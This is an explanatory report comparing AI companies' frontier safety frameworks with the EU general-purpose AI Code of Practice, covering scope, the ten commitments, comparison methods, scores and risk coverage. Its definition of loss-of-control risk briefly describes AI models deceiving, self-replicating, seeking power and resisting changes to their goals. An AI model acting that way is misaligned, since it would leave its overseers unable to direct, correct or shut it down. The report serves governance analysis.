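# How AI developers' safety frameworks compare with the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

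## What the Code's safety chapter asks, and of whom

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers of AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Its ten commitments cover how a company should manage the risk that its model contributes to large-scale harm.

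Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the process began in July 2024, involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and national governments, and included three rounds of consultation, some 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The Commission announced the final version on 10 July 2025 in a press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

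### The company frameworks that came first

Several of the companies concerned already had their own policies on severe risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first of these developer frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

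A typical framework is built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. A common example is the ability to give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The company tests new models to see whether they are near a threshold. If one is, the framework requires protection against misuse, such as filters on what the model will answer, and tighter security around the model's parameters, the numbers a thief would need to run it. Most frameworks also name the people who decide whether to release a model.

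The companies did all of this on their own authority. They chose the risks and the thresholds, and they could change both. In July 2025, the month the Code came out, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) drew on outside assessments of the companies and found that almost none had defined what level of risk they would accept. It concluded that the safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time. This judgement about the industry as a whole doesn't show which companies fell short on which requirement, and several have revised their frameworks since.

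### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission gives a rougher working test in the questions and answers on its guidelines for such models. A model passes if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Many models pass, but the safety chapter concerns a much smaller group, the general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

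The Act defines a systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the harm must be able to spread at scale to the products and services built on the model. The first condition changes as the most advanced models improve, so capabilities that count as high-impact one year may be ordinary two years later.

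Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Under the provision in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the figure in the working test above. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

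A company whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notification it may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the systemic-risk duties end when the company learns of the decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only in exceptional cases, which the Commission takes to mean modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. Open-source models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

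The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote it on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They say so in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the kind of models they had in mind. They also warned that the compute threshold would soon no longer single out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

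The procedure for contesting exists, as described above. The Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, although the same article requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary. The figure of 5 to 15 providers is therefore an assumption about how the Commission will apply the law. The Act does not cap the number of providers, and a commitment that suits a company with thousands of staff may be a poor fit for the fiftieth developer to cross the threshold. The chapter partly allows for this by letting small and mid-sized companies report in less detail.

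### What signing does in law

The duties themselves come from the Act and apply whether or not a company signs anything. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of an annotated edition of the Act, sets out four for providers of models with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
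- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development;
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Each of these takes up only a few lines of law. The phrase "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" could describe a year of laboratory work or a short memo. The Code is meant to settle what would count.

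A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) replaces it. The Commission has already accepted the Code as an adequate tool and has undertaken to concentrate, for signatories, on whether they keep to it. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", so it must first persuade the Commission that its own method is good enough.

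Article 55 lets providers "rely on" codes of practice to show compliance, but it gives a "presumption of conformity" only to those that follow harmonised standards. This presumption means that the regulator assumes a provider complies unless someone shows otherwise. CSET described the benefit of signing the Code as a presumption of conformity, which is stronger than the wording of Article 55. Signing is evidence of compliance but doesn't guarantee it. The Commission can still investigate signatories, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation of the Act.

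The Commission also says that the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act. That is strictly true, because signing is voluntary and companies can comply with the Act in another way. But the Code is the only detailed account of the four duties that the Commission has endorsed, so a company that doesn't sign can still expect its approach to be compared with the Code. CSET similarly called the Code a signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from everyone.

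### The ten commitments

In outline, signatories commit to the following.

1. They adopt a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework (the EU Framework), put it into practice and keep it up to date. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of its approval.
2. They identify the systemic risks of each model and write scenarios for how each could come about. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
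3. They analyse every risk on the list by testing the model, gathering outside information, tracing the paths to harm and estimating its probability and severity. The work goes on after release, when independent evaluators must have free access to the model.
4. They set criteria for an acceptable risk, normally as measurable systemic risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, and apply them with a safety margin for error and change. They go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if its risks are acceptable.
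5. They build in safety mitigations that hold up under deliberate attack, for instance by filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or opening access in stages.
6. They protect the model against theft and unauthorised access, to a standard derived from a Security Goal that names the attackers they mean to stop. This duty lasts until they delete the parameters or publish them for download.
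7. They send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day the model reaches the market, with a detailed justification for accepting its risks. For their most capable models they update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.
8. They assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, from the board to the operational teams, and provide the staff, money and computing power that the work needs.
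9. They track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.
10. They keep records for at least ten years after a model's release, and publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

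The duty to publish is weaker than it may look. CSET objected that its qualifications sharply limit outside scrutiny, and most of what the chapter requires developers to report goes only to the AI Office. Some developers were already voluntarily publishing long system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, so the Code may require them to publish less than they already do.

Commitment 1 is stricter than it looks because of two definitions in the chapter's glossary. "Best practice" means the method that providers of the models the chapter covers accept as the best available. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". The EU Framework and the model evaluations must both be state of the art, so a company cannot comply just by pointing out that its competitors do the same. The standard also rises over time, so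 a framework that met it in 2025 may no longer do so.

### The risk process, step by step

Measure 1.2 arranges Commitments 2 to 6 into one procedure. A signatory must complete it before placing a model on the market, and again when something, such as a serious incident or a marked gain in capability, has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. Between full rounds, the signatory runs lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points it has set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute.

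The full process has four steps. The company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. If they are not, it adds safety or security measures and starts again at the first step.

A hypothetical developer finds that its new model is good at finding flaws in software. Cyber offence is on its list of risks anyway. The developer tests how far the model can carry an attack unaided, estimates how likely and how severe serious harm would be, and compares the result with the tiers in its EU Framework. If the model has reached a tier that requires restricted access and close monitoring, and neither is in place, the developer may not release it yet. It puts both in place and repeats the whole sequence, because a safeguard can fail in ways the first analysis did not consider and the model may have changed in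 the meantime. The rule covers development and internal use as well as sale, so in principle an unacceptable risk can stop work on a model that no customer has seen.

The outcome depends on the third step, in which the company judges its own risks. The chapter requires acceptance criteria but doesn't set a level of risk that would be too high. The duty to define the criteria beforehand is a weaker safeguard against relaxing them just before a release than CSET thought. A signatory can still relax them by updating its EU Framework, which it may do at any time, provided that it records how and why in a changelog and shows the new version to the AI Office.

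The Future Society and other organisations complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on the providers' own declarations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the training compute figures that decide which models the rules cover.

### Dates, fines and signatories

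The duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code came out. For the first year the AI Office had no power to enforce them, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That year ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations of models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

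Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives incomplete or misleading information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested or refuses access to a model. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account the company's commitments under a code of practice. The article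 does not specify whether signing a code lowers the fine or breaking a commitment raises it.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta has refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

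The twenty-one signatories outnumber the 5 to 15 companies the chairs had in mind, but a company that signs the whole Code takes on the safety chapter only if it has a model with systemic risk. Many of the smaller firms presumably signed for the chapters on transparency and copyright. A more useful comparison is with the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. Eight of them have signed the full Code, and a ninth, xAI, has signed only the safety chapter.

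## How a company's framework is compared with the Code

A company that signs the Code commits to the duties in the safety chapter. To find out whether the company's own framework already met those duties, researchers compare the two texts requirement by requirement in a table usually called a crosswalk. Whoever builds the table has to make several choices, and each can change the result.

### Building a crosswalk

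A comparison must first specify which versions it uses, because both the company's framework and the Code change. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first edition, from August 2024, covered three policies, and the December 2025 edition covered twelve. The later edition used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies and used the same Anthropic text. They note that Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after their assessment had closed, so both comparisons describe a policy that has since been replaced.

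A company may also have more than one relevant document, so anyone who reads only one may record a gap that another fills. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues used only its Responsible Scaling Policy because they found that policy more comprehensive. OpenAI has had two frameworks since May 2026.

Next, each measure of the Code has to be split into separate duties, since one paragraph often holds several. Measure 1.3, on keeping the EU Framework current, contains at least five. A signatory must:

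- update the framework so that it stays state of the art;
- attach a changelog to every update, with the reasons, a version number and the date;
- assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its own adherence to it, no longer holds up;
- cover both adequacy and adherence in that assessment;
- give the AI Office unredacted access to each update within five business days.

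The next step is to search the company's framework for passages that match the Code. Companies use their own terms, so searching for the Code's wording isn't enough. The closest equivalent to a systemic risk tier is a "Critical Capability Level" at Google DeepMind and a "High" or "Critical" threshold at OpenAI. Google DeepMind comes very close to the Code's duty to assess the framework, promising to review both the framework's suitability and the company's adherence to it at least once a year. Microsoft promises to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, twice as often as the Code requires, but its passage on updates doesn't mention checking adherence. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework included a change log and a promise to publish each new version before it took effect. Naver, a South Korean internet company, wrote only that it would continuously update its framework.

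A reviewer must then grade each match. The simplest grades are "present" and "absent", and finer scales also allow for partial matches and hedged wording. A company commits to a safeguard if it writes "we will", but not if it writes "we may consider".

The comparison should also distinguish requirements that a framework doesn't mention from those it contradicts. Naver's passage on updates doesn't mention a changelog, but the company may keep one. Google DeepMind, as Stelling and colleagues point out, states that it attaches no explicit criteria for accepting risk to its capability levels for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, because these levels are exploratory. This conflicts with the Code, which requires such criteria for every systemic risk that a signatory identifies and always counts loss of control among those risks.

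Even a well-supported finding that a company's framework lacks something in the Code doesn't prove that the company is breaking the rules. According to METR, the researchers may have missed a passage, the company may fall outside the scope of the rules, the duty may not be in force yet, or the company may keep separate compliance documents.

### Twelve policies, nine elements

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies. For each element, it quotes the relevant passages company by company, usually with page numbers. It then prints the matching text of the Code and, for most elements, of California's Senate Bill 53, a law that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework.

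| Element | Policies that have it | Policies that lack it | Text of the Code that METR sets beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA | Measure 4.1 |
| Security of model weights (the parameters) | 11 | Naver | Commitment 6 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none | Commitment 5, Measure 5.1 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA | Measure 4.2 |
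| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI | Measure 4.2 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA | Appendix 3.2 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA | Measures 1.2 and 7.6 |
| Accountability | 12 | none | Measures 8.1 and 8.3 |
| Updating the policy | 12 | none | Measures 1.3 and 10.2 |

Elicitation, the element found in the fewest policies, means testing a model thoroughly enough to bring out everything it can do, for instance by giving it tools or training it not to refuse. Without it, a developer may conclude that a model is harmless when it has only been badly prompted. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, but in December 2025 five of the twelve policies had no counterpart to this requirement. One of the five was from xAI, which has signed the Code's safety chapter.

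The elements that all twelve policies share are less informative, because a count of 12 out of 12 shows only that every company has written something on the subject. A company qualifies for "updating the policy" with one sentence saying it intends to do so, as Naver does, and "accountability" covers everything from a named risk owner to an outside review of compliance.

METR drew up its list of elements from what the earliest policies had in common, almost a year before the Code was final, and added the Code's text later. A duty that no company had thought of would therefore have no row in the table. There is no row for serious incident reporting, which is the whole subject of Commitment 9, or for the safety margin that Commitment 4 requires. A company's framework could include all nine elements without covering either.

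Finding such gaps requires starting from the Code, as METR (2025) does in an example framework published in August. The framework begins with the Code's four specified risks, adds any others specific to the model, and sets capability tiers for each risk, with the mitigations required at each tier. A company's own framework could be checked against such a document, although METR's survey doesn't attempt this.

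### Scores in place of ticks

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, assessed how close the frameworks come to risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They turned an account of good practice in an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each group counts for a quarter of the total score. Within each group, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own view of what matters most.

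Each company receives one of seven grades on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A bare acknowledgement receives 10%, and a structured approach with important gaps receives 50%. Hedged promises score lower than firm ones. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups of criteria, and another did it for governance. Two more then checked the scores for consistency. The 780 grades are published with the quotations and reasoning behind them.

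One criterion is how often a company tests its models. Anthropic scored 100% because its policy set both a fixed interval (six months) and a trigger based on growth in computing power. Naver, near the bottom overall, scored 90% for quarterly tests, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. METR found that nine policies cover the same subject, so at least four companies with a tick in METR's table scored 10% or less here.

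The table below sets the overall scores beside the number of METR's elements that each policy contains.

| Company | Elements found by METR (of 9) | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues | Position on the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | signed |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | signed |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | not on the list of signatories |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | refused to sign |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | signed (as Google) |
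| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | signed |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | signed |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | signed the safety chapter only |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | not on the list of signatories |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | not on the list of signatories |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | not on the list of signatories |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | signed |

The two methods put the companies in roughly the same order, but six companies with a full set of ticks range from 34% down to 18%. Neither measure has much to do with who signed. Meta has all nine elements and scores slightly above Google DeepMind, while Cohere signed the Code and comes last on both counts. (Cohere's framework is mostly about risks to its business customers, and the company may have no model that the safety chapter covers.)

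The median score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. The gap varies by group. In governance, the best provisions would score 75% against a median of 20%, so good provisions exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the best provisions would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do this part well.

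Anthropic's score of 34% is measured against a deliberately aspirational benchmark, not against the Code. The researchers note that some of their criteria resemble provisions of the Code, but they leave a proper mapping to future work. Some criteria, such as seeking public input on how much risk to accept, have no direct counterpart in the Code's text as METR quotes it. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi that came third.

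Rankings also depend on what the assessors read. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates the companies on a broader range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta does better when only the framework counts because its framework makes more explicit commitments, particularly on how harm could come about and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Reading only the frameworks is more useful for a comparison with Commitment 1, which is about the framework itself, but it is a poor guide to how safely either company behaves.

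### Measure 4.2 at three levels of detail

Under Measure 4.2 of Commitment 4, a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. The company must also deal with risks that look likely to become unacceptable soon.

The gap looks small when policies are graded only on whether an element is present or absent. Eight of the twelve policies, all but those of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI, contain conditions for halting development. NVIDIA's is counted among the eight because of one sentence, which mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't specify what would make a pause necessary or who would order it.

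On the finer scale nobody does well. Stelling and colleagues have a criterion for a clear policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short, and the highest score on it is 50%. Four companies share that score, each with a different weakness:

- OpenAI commits to halting development at its Critical threshold but doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic commits to pausing the training of more capable models, with weaker language about deployment.
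- Meta will stop if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that already exists elsewhere may not count.
- xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in an emergency.

The other eight companies score 25% or less.

xAI has no conditions for halting development in METR's table but shares the top score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. The results differ because METR required a commitment to stop building a model, while Stelling and colleagues gave credit for shutting down one that is already running. Measure 4.2 is about the decision to go ahead, which comes before any emergency shutdown, so METR's blank entry is the better guide for this measure.

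Comparing each of the measure's duties separately gives a different result again. The table below does this for three of the companies, using the passages METR quotes from their policies.

| Duty in Measure 4.2 | Amazon | Microsoft | OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop development if risks are unacceptable | not mentioned | yes | yes, at the Critical threshold |
| Hold back release | yes | yes | yes, from the High threshold up |
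| Stop internal use | not mentioned | not mentioned | partly: the framework covers some agents that only OpenAI uses |
| Act on risks that are foreseeable soon | not mentioned | not mentioned | partly: extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical |

In METR's table, Amazon is the only one of the three companies with a gap. In this comparison all three have gaps, and Microsoft matches only two of the four duties. The comparison also shows more precisely where Amazon falls short. Amazon has a firm rule against releasing a model without adequate safeguards, but in these passages it makes no commitment about the period before release. That period matters because someone can steal a dangerous model before its release.

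Finer grading can also give a company credit that a table of ticks would miss. For example, OpenAI's phrase about forecasts partly addresses a duty that METR's rows on halting don't separate out. But finer grading takes more work and judgement. Two careful readers could disagree on whether "deployment" in Microsoft's framework includes internal use, and grading a whole chapter would involve hundreds of similar decisions.

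### OpenAI's own account

Companies can also make the comparison themselves. On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a statement on how it had strengthened its practices "in line with the EU framework". The statement lists long-standing activities such as testing before release, system cards and the use of outside testers, but it doesn't go through the Code measure by measure. It refers readers to the Frontier Governance Framework, a document from two months earlier, for the detail.

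OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. The document is both the public summary of the company's EU Framework and the framework that California requires under the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53). According to the announcement, OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

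This document comes much closer to matching the Code point by point. The chapter on risk follows the Code's sequence of identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and mitigating them. Its definition of cyber offence repeats most of the Code's wording. Copied wording makes matches easy to find, but it is weak evidence of what a company does, since a company can restate a duty without acting on it.

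The five duties in Measure 1.3 are a fair test of a company's framework, and OpenAI's document covers three of them well. OpenAI commits to keeping the document state of the art and to assessing it at least once every 12 months. The assessment will consider whether the framework is adequate, and if OpenAI finds that it hasn't kept to the Code, it will draw up a plan to fix this. OpenAI partly meets the changelog duty, because it promises a changelog for "material" updates and the Code requires one for any update. The document doesn't mention giving the AI Office access within five business days.

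For Measure 4.2, the new document is less explicit than the older Preparedness Framework. In the new document, OpenAI states that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high, but says only that it may approve development and internal use when the risks are acceptable. Its outright commitment to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, so the two documents have to be read together, as OpenAI intends.

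OpenAI openly acknowledges at least one clear shortfall. It has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. The Code requires measurable tiers for every identified risk, and OpenAI itself lists manipulation as one.

Even so, the document is OpenAI's description of its own practices, not an audit, and OpenAI chose what to include. It cites a numbered provision of the Code only once, for an exception to updating Model Reports, so readers have to work out which practice is supposed to satisfy which duty. The document is good evidence of what the company is prepared to state in public, but much weaker evidence that it complies.

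### What public documents can't settle

All these comparisons rely on what companies have written, and a company may not do what it has promised. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report much like a system card) although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The comparisons can also underrate a company that has careful internal practices but publishes little about them. The researchers concede that without independent audits an outsider can't tell these cases apart. Their scores also don't measure the quality of a promised process, so a company that sets a capability threshold far too high still gets credit for having one.

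Relying on drafts can also make a comparison wrong. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Anyone who relied on the draft would have credited xAI with a commitment that isn't in the final framework. Similarly, someone who uses a draft of the Code may fault a company for missing a requirement that isn't in the final text, or may overlook one that the drafters added late.

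The hardest limit on the comparison comes from the Code itself, under which only the AI Office sees the full text. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries only where necessary, and these may leave out anything that would weaken a company's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

A comparison based on public documents can show that a company has publicly committed itself to something, but it can rarely show that a commitment is missing from the framework the regulator holds. OpenAI's public summary, for example, has no tiers for harmful manipulation and doesn't mention the five-day rule. The tiers are probably missing from the full framework too, since OpenAI explains why it considers the subject immature. The five-day rule is more likely to be a detail that OpenAI follows but left out of the summary. Only OpenAI and the AI Office can check whether these inferences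 are right.

Some of what outsiders can read is available because California law requires large developers to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code requires publication only where necessary. California also requires developers to publish any material change within 30 days, along with their reasons for it. Measure 10.2 of the Code sets no deadline, and OpenAI's promise to publish its changelog within 30 days follows California's timetable.

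## Which risks the frameworks cover

Commitment 2 sets the scope of the rest of the safety chapter, because a signatory has to analyse, limit and guard against only the risks it has identified. Measure 2.1 automatically includes four "specified" risks and requires the signatory to search for any others.

### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter, defines the four:

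- CBRN risks come from models that enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. A model may make a weapon much easier for a malicious person to obtain, or make its effects much worse, at any stage from design to use.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to a change of goals.
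- Cyber offence means large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Here too a model may lower the barriers or increase the impact, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

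A company can't remove one of these risks from the list by arguing that its model is harmless. It may conclude that the risk is acceptable, but only after analysing it.

### The search for further risks

Signatories start their search for systemic risks from the five areas of harm in the Act's definition, including public health and fundamental rights. They must draw on a list of examples, including major accidents, public mental health, freedom of expression, privacy, discrimination, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. They must also take into account outside research, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific advisers.

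The company then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. To stay on the list, a risk must meet the Act's three conditions for a systemic risk, one of which is that it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Other features, such as speed and irreversibility, strengthen the case for keeping it. The sources the company considers include what the model can do, its tendencies (such as discriminatory bias) and its circumstances (such as the number of people who use it).

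Suppose a developer worries that users will become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. Public mental health is among the Code's examples, so dependence is a candidate systemic risk. The developer reads the research and its users' complaints, and finds that a persuasive model with a huge audience could do a lot of damage. But if older, weaker chatbots cause just as much dependence, the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and the developer can drop it. A company could argue much the same about discrimination or breaches of privacy. The Code therefore requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, but they may do so without identifying any as systemic.

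Company frameworks contain little about searching for new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies between 0% and 10% on their commitments to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares five companies' frameworks with the Code, gives Meta more credit for holding expert workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designing new assessments when it finds any. The two evaluations probably differ because Stelling and colleagues were looking mainly for open-ended testing of models, which the Code also requires. Google DeepMind promises to keep assessing whether there are other areas of severe risk, but doesn't describe how.

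OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research, outside experts and governments. OpenAI ended up with exactly the four risks that the Code specifies. It may have reached that result honestly, but it doesn't name any other risk that it considered and rejected. The framework's definition of systemic risk gives as examples more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but harm to fundamental rights could be widespread without reaching either figure.

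NVIDIA and Cohere, two of the lowest-scoring companies in the last section's comparison, come closer to the Code here. According to METR, NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale as a potential risk, and Cohere's framework covers illegal discriminatory outputs and child sexual exploitation. Both sell mainly to businesses, and those customers' legal exposure may explain why they include these risks.

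For each risk that remains on the list, Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for how it could happen. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. In one of Meta's scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skills learn enough to carry out complex chemical and biological work.

### Coverage of the four risks

METR's December 2025 survey of twelve policies includes a table of the threats each one covers, but the rows for OpenAI and Anthropic are now incomplete or out of date.

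METR listed the three "Tracked Categories" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published five months after METR's survey, names all four of the Code's risks.

METR listed CBRN weapons, autonomous AI research and cyber operations for Anthropic, although the company's policy included cyber operations only as an emerging risk under evaluation. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company wants to keep this policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and meets wider legal requirements through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic states on its voluntary commitments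 page that this framework covers all four of the Code's risks.

The table below combines these updates with METR's findings for the other companies, which date from December 2025.

| Framework | CBRN | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | chemical and biological only | yes, with a separate threshold for automated research | no threshold found | no threshold found |
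| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (as the company describes it) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under research | self-improvement; related abilities under research | yes | no |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | yes, but the upper tiers mention only chemical and biological threats | yes | yes | named, but without tiers |
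| Google DeepMind | yes | misalignment (exploratory) and AI research | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | advanced autonomy, including AI research | yes | no |
| Amazon | yes | automated AI research only | yes | no |
| xAI | yes | yes | yes | not listed |
| Meta | chemical and biological only | no | yes | no |
| NVIDIA | yes | no, though autonomy affects its risk ratings | yes | yes |
| Cohere | no | no | malware and insecure code | no |

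Manipulation is the risk the frameworks most often omit. Of the twelve policies METR surveyed, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's addressed it, and only Google DeepMind's addressed all four risks. The twelve include policies from G42, Magic and Naver, which the table does not show.

### AI research and loss of control

Amazon's framework has a threshold for automated AI research but none for loss of control. Whether that threshold matches the Code's loss-of-control risk depends on how the two are related. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as one possible source of risk, and its definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models on their own, but it doesn't treat the two as the same thing.

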